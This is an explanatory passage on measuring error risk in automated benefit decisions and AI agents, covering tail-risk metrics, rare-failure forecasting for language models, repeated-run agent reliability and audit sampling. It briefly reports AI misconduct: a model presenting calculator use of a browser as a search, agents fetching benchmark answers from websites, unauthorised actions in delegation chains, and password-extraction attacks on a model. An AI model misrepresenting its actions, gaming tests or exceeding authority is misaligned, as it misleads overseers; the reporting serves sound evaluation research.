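*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2021) proposes insuring people against wrong forecasts, since no forecast can be guaranteed correct for each person. In its example, Alice gains $10 if a medical product works for her and loses $2 if it doesn't. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so she expects to gain $4, but she can't tell whether the forecast is right for her. She therefore makes a bet with the forecaster in which she pays $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it doesn't, so she ends up with $4 either way.

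This bet is fair by the forecaster's own estimate. If Alice's true chance is only 10%, the forecaster loses an average of $4.80 on it. But a forecaster who makes many such bets only needs to avoid losing on average across all of them, which is much easier than being right about each person.

People could exploit the offer by betting when they know more than the forecaster. To counter this, Zhao and Ermon's algorithm adjusts the forecasts, and a margin of uncertainty around them, according to past gains and losses. They prove that the forecaster's average loss per bet shrinks towards zero however people bet, as long as the stakes are capped. With a margin, Alice's result is predictable only to within a range. In a simulation with real flight data and invented passenger preferences, an airline offered insurance against delays on these terms. Cautious passengers bought more tickets, and both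 the airline's revenue and the total benefit rose.

The agency could offer a similar bet to the woman with irregular shifts. It estimates a 91% chance that she is eligible, and if the approval is wrong, she will have to repay, say, 1,000. In a bet that is fair at those odds, she would pay the agency 90 if the award stood and receive 910 if it didn't, so after any repayment she would lose 90 either way. Since the true risk for people with her record is 10%, not 9%, the agency would lose an average of 10 on each such bet.

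This would protect her budget without making the decision any more accurate. It also requires the true outcome to become known, which may never happen after a wrongful refusal. Money may not make up for some harms, such as an eviction. And if her award stood, she would have to pay 90 even though no mistake had been made.

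## How are rare and severe errors estimated?

In the agency's 2% error rate, a payment that is 10 short counts the same as a refusal that gets a family evicted. Several methods can estimate how bad the worst errors are, or how often a rare one happens, from far fewer cases than the agency will eventually decide. These methods work only if the test covers the kinds of case that cause such errors, and they seldom identify who will be affected.

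### Two systems with the same average loss

Suppose two systems each decide 100,000 claims a month. System A underpays 10,000 claimants by 10 each. System B wrongly denies 20 families 5,000 each. Both cost claimants 100,000 in total.

A *high quantile* of loss, also known as value at risk, is a level that few cases exceed. For example, the 99% quantile is the smallest value with at least 99% of losses at or below it. *Expected shortfall*, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases.

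| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a loss | 10,000 | 20 |
| Loss on each of them | 10 | 5,000 |
| Average loss over all claims | 1 | 1 |
| 99% quantile | 10 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 10 | 100 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.01% | 10 | 5,000 |

For system B, the worst 1% is 1,000 claims. Of these, 20 lost 5,000 each and 980 lost nothing, so the average loss is 100. The 99% quantile is zero because 99.98% of all claims lost nothing. A manager who watched only that quantile would think system B was safer.

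*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats the mean, the quantile and expected shortfall as weighted averages of the same ranked losses. The mean weights all the losses equally, the quantile puts all the weight on one point in the ranking, and expected shortfall spreads the weight evenly over the worst share of losses.

The exact formula for expected shortfall matters when many losses are equal. *SHARP* (2026), which compares language models by their average risk on the worst 5% of prompts, averages every loss at or above the quantile. In system B, the 99% quantile is zero and no claim has a loss below zero, so that formula would average all the claims and give the overall mean of 1. *READY or Not* (2026), which applies expected shortfall to AI agents before deployment, uses a version that stays well defined for data like these.

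Expected shortfall is hard to estimate from a small sample. If auditors check 1,000 random decisions by system B, they have an 82% chance of finding none of the ruinous errors and estimating the shortfall at zero. If they find one, the estimate is 500, five times the true figure. *READY or Not* therefore requires a confidence limit as well as an estimate, and tells operators to set the loss function, tail share and tolerance before they see the results.

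### The rule of three

Suppose every decision carries the same risk p of a severe error, and auditors check n independent decisions and find no such error. The probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the *rule of three*, which gave the earlier 1% limit for 300 clean cases. The agency needs about three million clean cases to say that the rate is below one in a million. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the general formula for early medical trials, where 95% may not be the right confidence level.

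Drug safety specialists use the rule for side effects that a trial did not observe. The rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 30 of the 300 clean cases came from pensioners, the limit for pensioners is about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If the agency's auditors recognise only half of the severe errors they come across, the limit supported by 300 clean cases rises from 1% to 2%.

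A low rate can still produce failures at high volume. The probability of at least one failure in N independent decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For the agency, which decides 1.2 million claims a year, this gives:

| Risk per decision | Clean cases needed to support it | Chance of a failure in a month | Chance of a failure in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
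| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 9.5% | 70% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1.0% | 11% |

So even if a test of three million decisions, as many as the agency makes in two and a half years, found no severe errors, there could still be a 70% chance of one in the following year.

Measuring a low error rate takes more data than setting an upper bound on it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within a standard error of one in a million would take about 10 million runs.

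### Forecasting beyond the test set

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so each query has its own probability of producing an unwanted answer. A test without failures can therefore still contain near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to predict failures in a much larger deployment. The forecast takes four steps.

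1. **Measure.** The analyst estimates this probability, p, for every query in the test set, for instance by drawing many answers to each one and counting the unwanted ones.
2. **Rescale.** She converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. **Fit.** She takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above it.
4. **Extend.** She continues the line to rarer queries.

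Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which the top of a distribution follows such a line. The relevant curve is the Gumbel distribution. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the fitted line passes through the first two rows of this table:

| One query in | Failure probability at least | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test set |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | Test set |
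| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 12.9% | Forecast |

On this line, ln p moves a third of the way to zero with each tenfold increase in queries, from −6.9 to −4.6 to −3.1 to −2.0.

Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

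Some of the misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. But many of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

For most of these forecasts, the researchers saved computation by taking the probability of one fixed wording of the unwanted answer directly from the model instead of sampling repeatedly. This leaves out every other wording. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they drew 100 to 500 answers per query and counted the unwanted ones. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 1.5.

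The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same population as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the populations differ. Because the line is fitted to ten values, it depends on which queries were in the test.

### When the test misses a kind of case

The forecast can fail even if the test and the deployment draw on the same population. Suppose one claim in 10,000 is of a kind that the agency's system handles very badly. A test of 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of containing no claims of that kind, while a month of 100,000 claims will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the line is fitted only to the other claims, and the forecast is too low.

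Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found underestimates on real prompts too. They took prompts from chats marked as toxic in a public collection and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

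A drift score can't rule this problem out. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be as close as you like in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the PSI is based on, and still differ by any amount in their highest risks if the deployment is large enough. If the kind of claim the system handles badly grew from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, it would add about 0.0002 to the PSI, while the number of such claims would rise from one a month to ten.

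OpenAI has tested another forecasting method against what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5.

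The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, not to changes in what users asked. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

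OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### Training a model to have a more predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly and randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the deployment's highest risks from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

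They tried this on a small language model that had instructions never to reveal a password. The forecaster used 44 attempts to extract the password to predict the highest leak probability among 891 others. About 0.3% of the attempts were much more effective than the rest, so the 44 usually included none of them. Their training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training only to reduce leaks cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely.

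The advantage was smaller in a navigation game with rare traps, where the new method cut the squared error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training for a better score cut it by a factor of 15. After a simple correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

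A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. The main version of the method blocks adjustments aimed at raising any input's risk. When the researchers removed that safeguard and kept the same split throughout training, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability rose from about 11% to over 50%.

Training against a risk score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. The password score covered only the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

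### Sampling where failures are common

*Importance sampling* finds more rare failures by testing risky cases more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight in the estimate. Suppose all 20 of system B's ruinous errors fall among the 1,000 claims a month from people with two addresses. A random audit of 1,000 decisions would find 0.2 of them on average. If auditors take half of their 1,000 cases from these claims, they will find about ten. These claims are 1% of the total and 50% of the audit, so each error counts as 1/50. The estimate is 10 × (1/50) / 1,000, or 0.02%, which is the true rate.

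To estimate how often a language model makes a rare error, an analyst can sample answers from a second version that fails more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the second version. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by shifting the model's internal activations towards unsafe answers. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

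In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights, and they estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, in the setting easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller of their two models, 128 samples per estimate typically gave an answer within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs. The events were checkable, such as the appearance of particular words, and the models had only 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

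Another approach reaches the rare event in steps and needs no access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied it to excessively long answers. An analyst might send a batch of prompts, keep the 10% with the longest answers, generate variations of those prompts whose answers also exceed the cutoff length, and repeat. After three rounds, the answers are so long that only one prompt in 1,000 produces them, since 10% × 10% × 10% is 0.1%. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts were made by converting random numbers into strings of words. The resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

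All these methods can miss a type of failure that the sampling rarely reaches. Suppose system B also ruins one in 10,000 ordinary claimants, or about ten more people a month. There is a 95% chance that the audit's 500 ordinary claims include none of these cases, so the estimate would probably omit a third of the ruinous errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't use the weights of the failures they observe to confirm that they haven't missed others.

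Underestimating the rate of a rare error makes a system look safer than it is, but ordinary measures of accuracy penalise underestimates no more than overestimates of the same size. For example, if the true rate is one in 10,000, estimates of zero and two in 10,000 have the same squared error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scores that can penalise underestimates more heavily and still work when the estimate is zero.

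### Whether these methods find the failing case

According to the forecast in the earlier table, one query in 100,000 will have at least a 12.9% chance of failure. The forecast doesn't identify that query, but methods that search for failures can come closer to doing so.

Kim and colleagues gave three language models simple maths problems, with about 100,000 versions of each problem that varied the names and numbers. The failures clustered on particular values. In one problem about coloured balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. In the most striking cases for the other two models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures. The researchers' sampling method increasingly concentrates on such values. On the problem where it helped most, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random testing, but the reduction on every other problem was less than 20-fold.

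An operator who knows the risky value can send cases with that value to a person, though most of them will be fine. If one version in 20 contained the risky fraction and 0.03% of all versions failed, about 0.5% of the versions with that fraction would fail. Similarly, officials could prevent system B's 20 ruinous refusals by reviewing all 1,000 claims from people with two addresses, but they would find no ruinous error in the other 980.

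For a language model, repeated sampling can also put an upper bound on the risk of failure for one exact query. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent answers without a failure put that risk below 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided whoever judges the answers recognises every failure. The bound may not hold if the query is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 queries in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

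The agency's model always gives the same record the same score. If an analyst ran the claim of the woman with irregular shifts 3,000 times, the model would approve it every time, and the analyst would learn nothing about the second job.

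## How is reliability measured when an AI agent acts differently on each run?

An *AI agent* is a language model that works through a task by calling software tools. Unlike the agency's scoring model, it may approve a claim in one run and refuse the same claim in the next. Testers can therefore run an agent repeatedly on a task whose right outcome they know, and estimate its risk of error on that task. This comes closer to measuring the risk in a single decision than any metric over a batch does. But a useful estimate takes many runs, most published scores average over tasks, and nobody knows the right outcome of a live claim in advance.

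### Why the same claim can get different decisions

Suppose the agency replaces its model with an agent that reads the application, looks up tax and address records, asks the claimant questions and then decides. Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the agent might ask about other jobs in one run and not in another. If it asks, the woman with irregular shifts mentions her second job and the agent refuses the claim, which it would otherwise approve.

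In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed, and repeated runs still differed. They point to tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) investigates three more sources of variation: changes in the software the agent is using, ambiguous instructions and differences in the agent's plan. An early difference also changes what the agent has to work with at later steps.

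In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents scored 0.87 for consistency in the sequence of tools they used, but only 0.69 for consistency in the inputs they gave those tools. The agency's agent might check payslips in every run but request three months of them in one run and twelve in another.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Average success can't distinguish these two agents:

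| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate by task | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| All of eight runs succeed (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) | over 99.99% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The measure *pass^k* is the probability that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. For agent A, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. Each task's success rate must be raised to the power k before averaging. Raising agent B's average to the eighth power would also give 43%, less than half its true pass^8.

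*Outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64.

A user can foresee agent B's failures. One trial of each task shows which tasks it can't do, and if those tasks all involve self-employed claimants, the agency can send those claims to staff. Agent A could fail on any claim, and its past failures don't help predict which claims it will get wrong next.

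For some claimants, though, agent B is much worse, because it gets their claims wrong every time and running it again doesn't help. The agency could run agent A three times on each claim and take the majority decision, which would cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8% if the runs were independent.

An agent can also be highly consistent and still perform poorly. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 16.7% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with 50.3% accuracy has 0.55.

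### What repeated runs establish about one task

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain how to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on one task. The estimate of pass^5 is the share of all possible groups of five runs that contain no failure:

(ways to choose 5 of the 18 successes) / (ways to choose 5 of the 20 runs) = 8,568 / 15,504 = 55%

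Raising the observed 90% to the fifth power gives 59%. That shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average.

An agent that succeeds in 20 out of 20 runs can still fail at the same task later. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero in this case, but Milletarì and Kundu warn against reading that as certainty. The calculation behind the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the risk of failure for that task at 45% after five runs without a failure and 14% after 20.

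This limit holds only if the runs happen under the same conditions and the tester knows the right outcome. On a live claim, the right outcome isn't yet known, so repeated runs measure only how often the agent reaches the same decision. Disagreement between runs can be a useful warning, and *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* cites a study of question-answering agents in which inconsistency predicted failure. Agreement is weaker evidence, because an agent that never asks about second jobs may wrongly approve the woman with irregular shifts in all 20 runs. The agency would also have to do the extra runs in a copy of its systems, because runs in the live system might each issue a payment.

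Nor can more runs make up for having too few tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, the squared standard error of the average success rate is

(variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N) / M

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. If testers ran 20 randomly chosen tasks 100 times each, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points for agent A but 6.7 points for agent B, because agent B's result depends on how many of the 20 tasks happened to be impossible. A tester who treated each agent's 2,000 runs as separate tasks would get 0.7 points for both.

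Testing each task only once also adds noise to comparisons between models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which compared four models, single-run evaluations changed the ranking 29.3% of the time.

### The twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues studied how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and grouped twelve measures for AI agents under four headings. Each measure ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

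| Heading | What it covers | How to calculate the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4 measures) | Whether repeated runs match | Outcome consistency; similarity in the types of action and in their order; steadiness of cost and time |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, new data formats and reworded requests | Accuracy under the changed conditions / normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
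| Predictability (3) | Whether stated confidence matches success | 1 − calibration error; AUROC; 1 − Brier score |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Share of tasks without a violation; 1 − average severity of violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier measure standing for predictability. Safety has a separate score:

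1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Low-severity violations have a severity of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because serious violations are rare, and an average would hide them. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%.

In Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the model scored 0.80 for consistency, 0.92 for robustness and 0.69 for predictability, with an overall score of 0.81. The overall score excludes safety, where the model scored 0.97. Including it would have raised the overall score to 0.85, even though the model broke a rule in about 5% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.625, between medium and high.

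The safety score is an average, so an agent with a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks and one with a high-severity violation in 1% would both score 0.99. The robustness ratio can also hide changes in which tasks an agent solves. An agent that solved half the tasks as originally worded and only the other half after rewording would score a perfect 1.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each measure separately and setting a minimum for each before testing begins. This prevents a strong result on one measure from offsetting a weak one on another, but an agent can still meet every minimum and fail the same task every time.

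Engineers usually define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that their measures don't give this probability. For an agent that may meet any website or request, people have not yet agreed on what counts as a failure, which tasks to expect or which conditions to assume. Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as a first step while work on those questions continues.

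Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, think established engineering methods can still apply if the operator defines failures, specifies the conditions of use and documents the evidence. They add two headings, recoverability (whether people can reverse an agent's mistakes) and governability (whether people can audit its decisions). They also want operators to record how much work an agent did, because a failure rate can't be calculated from a count of failures alone. Any change to the model, prompt or tools requires new tests of whatever it affects.

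### What improved in 15 models, and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The team also reworded the requests, changed the data formats and made tools fail at random.

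Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Calibration improved noticeably. The newest models also broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models already handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but some still failed on reworded requests. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. The models' ability to distinguish likely successes from likely failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some recent models got worse.

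Some of these results depend on how the team measured them. A language model judged the safety violations, and the team ran the agents with only one software set-up per benchmark. The team also found that agents could get the GAIA answers, in some cases directly from websites that hosted them, and blocked those routes for the final version.

Readers of an earlier version found that the outcome-consistency formula wrongly scored any task with mixed results as zero. With five runs per task, agent A would average 0.59 under the old formula and 0.71 under the new one. The new average is above agent A's long-run value of 0.64 because five runs often all succeed by chance. For the same reason, an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 under the new formula, although its long-run value is 0.

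A more basic objection is that separate measures are unnecessary because better models will become reliable without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect. Below that, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways, as agents A and B do.

Some evidence supports the objection. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran five OpenAI models five more times on tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers. The most accurate agent was also the most consistent. This is partly arithmetic, since an agent with average success a can't have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². The agents in this test succeeded 93% of the time, which puts the minimum at 0.74. Their high accuracy did not make them predictable, however. Their stated confidence averaged only 32.1% and separated right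 answers from wrong ones no better than random guessing.

### Repeated runs of newer models

As of 25 November 2026, Princeton's tracker included no models released after May, so it can't show whether newer models do better on all twelve measures. Several other studies have run newer models repeatedly.

The largest is by Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, who gave 18 models 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. They reset the records before every run and checked the final state of the database. Three of the results were:

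| Model | Average success | Tasks on which all 20 runs succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by nine points on average success and by 30 points on success in all 20 runs. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would pass all 20 runs on only about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on far more, so it is more like agent B than agent A. It almost always completes many tasks and often fails others. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of tasks, but retrying helps only if someone notices that a run has failed, and many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the records.

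Milletarì and Kundu compared the same Qwen model before and after extra training on such tasks. In banking support, average success rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls could be due to chance, but an update that improves the average may still increase the risk of failure in particular kinds of case.

An overall score can also stay steady while results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score averaged 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Yet it passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 every time.

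Other failures recur on every attempt. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the agents got no task right on all three attempts. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra got each task either right all three times or wrong all three times.

Repeating one case doesn't test whether an agent can handle every case of the same type. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested this by changing the records and field values while keeping the operation the same. Agents succeeded on all ten such cases 69.4% of the time for catalogue requests, 55.0% for creating forms, and 0% for every category that required reading or calculating a displayed value. An agent that decided one claimant's case correctly 20 times could still wrongly decide the case of the next claimant with irregular shifts.

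### How errors build up over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps before it decides. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the steps are independent and any mistake spoils the result, the chance of a correct decision is 0.99 raised to the number of steps:

| Steps | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 40 | 67% |
| 100 | 37% |

A dashboard that reported accuracy per step would show 99% in every row. But a simple claim might take five steps, while the claim of the woman with irregular shifts might take 40 because the agent has to check payslips from many weeks. Her risk of a wrong decision would then be 33%, compared with 5% for the simple claim.

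In real systems, errors at different steps are rarely independent and may cluster on difficult claims. If ten steps each have a 1% error rate, 99% of decisions are correct when all the steps fail on the same claims, but only 90% are correct when each step fails on different ones. Agents can also correct a mistake. But a step that is right 99% of the time in tests with complete records may do worse when an earlier step has left something out.

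An analyst can avoid assuming that steps are independent by measuring how often each step is right when all earlier steps were right. Multiplying those rates gives the exact probability of a run without errors. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors grow over long runs as an open research question.

Dependence between errors matters more when one agent checks another. Suppose the first agent gets 10% of claims wrong and the checker misses one in ten of those errors, so 1% of claims end in an uncorrected error. If both agents use the same model and misread the same payslips, the checker could miss every error, and the rate would stay at 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. They advise against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently, and recommend measuring how often the components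 fail at the same time.

They also cite experiments on agents that delegate work to other agents. In some of these systems, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more tasks. An agency that monitored only the completion rate would see an improvement and miss the increase in unauthorised actions.

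## What does checking the decisions themselves establish?

Checking a decision means working out the right answer independently and comparing it with the system's answer. A sound check establishes whether that decision was right, which no aggregate metric can do. Checking a random sample shows which of the sampled decisions were right and gives an estimate of the average error among the rest, but establishing whether each remaining decision was right would require checking it too.

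### What a sample of 400 establishes

Suppose auditors draw 400 of March's 100,000 decisions at random, reinvestigate each claim and find eight wrong decisions. The estimated error rate is 8/400, or 2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.9% to 3.9%. The chance of finding eight or more errors would be only 2.5% if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, as would the chance of finding eight or fewer if it were at the top. March therefore probably had between 870 and 3,900 wrong decisions. Auditing 1,600 decisions and finding 32 errors would narrow the interval to between 1.4% and 2.8%.

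This estimate needs no assumptions about the model or drift, because random selection is enough to make the sample representative. It would also detect the effect of April's change in the income limit, which no drift score could, because the auditors would apply the new law. With 12,000 wrong decisions in the month, they would find about 48 errors in a sample of 400.

The audit establishes whether each of 400 claims was decided correctly. If the true error rate is 2% and the agency corrects the eight errors found, about 1,992 unidentified wrong decisions remain among the other 99,600 claims.

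Checking every claim would be expensive. At 20 minutes each, checking 100,000 claims a month would take more than 200 full-time staff, and they would make mistakes too. If they got 1% of claims wrong whatever the system had decided, they would miss 20 of the 2,000 errors and overturn 980 correct decisions. The agency would then have 1,000 wrong decisions a month instead of 2,000.

### Why approvals and refusals need separate samples

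In March the agency approved 74,000 claims and refused 26,000, so a random sample of 400 would contain only about 104 refusals. If four of those were wrong, the estimated error rate for refusals would be 3.8%, with an interval from about 1% to 10%. That range is too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to appeal.

The agency can draw a separate sample from each kind of decision instead:

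| | Decisions in March | Audited | Wrong | Estimated error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 74,000 | 400 | 5 | 1.25% | 0.4% to 2.9% |
| Refusals | 26,000 | 400 | 15 | 3.75% | 2.1% to 6.1% |

The analyst weights each estimate by its share of decisions, which gives an overall error rate of 0.74 × 1.25% + 0.26 × 3.75%, or 1.9%. Dividing the 20 errors by the 800 audited decisions would overstate the rate at 2.5%, because refusals make up half of the audit but only 26% of all decisions.

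Refusals are also harder to audit, since people who get no money have little reason to answer an auditor's letter. Suppose 100 of the 400 refused claimants never reply and the auditors find 15 errors among the other 300. The error rate in the sample could then be anything from 3.75%, if all 100 unchecked refusals were right, to 28.75%, if they were all wrong.

### How the United States audits food assistance

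The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income people in the United States buy food. States run it, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees them. SNAP audits don't depend on whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision, so an agency that automates decisions could copy them.

According to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*, states review about 50,000 cases a year, checking the facts against other sources and interviewing the households. USDA then reviews some of those cases again and uses a regression to combine the two sets of findings. This resembles prediction-powered methods, which use a few accurate labels to correct many less accurate ones. When a reviewer finds an error, the state has to repay the household or recover the money.

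Federal rules require separate samples of "active" and "negative" cases, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) sets out. Each sample has its own error rate:

| | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Households covered | Those receiving benefits | Those that a state refused, suspended or cut off |
| What the percentage counts | Money | Cases |
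| What counts as an error | Overpayments and underpayments above a threshold | Wrong decisions, and faults in notices, procedures or timing |
| 2023 fiscal year | 11.68% | 44.5% |
| 2025 fiscal year | 10.62% | 38.3% |

USDA (2026) reports the latest payment error rate and puts the errors at $10.1 billion. The latest figure for negative cases is in a table from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), the *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026).

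The payment error rate measures the dollar size of errors, not the share of households with a wrong decision. Suppose a state pays every household $600 a month. A rate of 10% could mean that every household should have received $540, or that one in ten should have received nothing and the state paid the others correctly. If every household should have received $550, the 2025 rate would be zero, because that year's reviews excluded errors of $57 or less. The rate also doesn't measure fraud, since most of the errors are unintentional.

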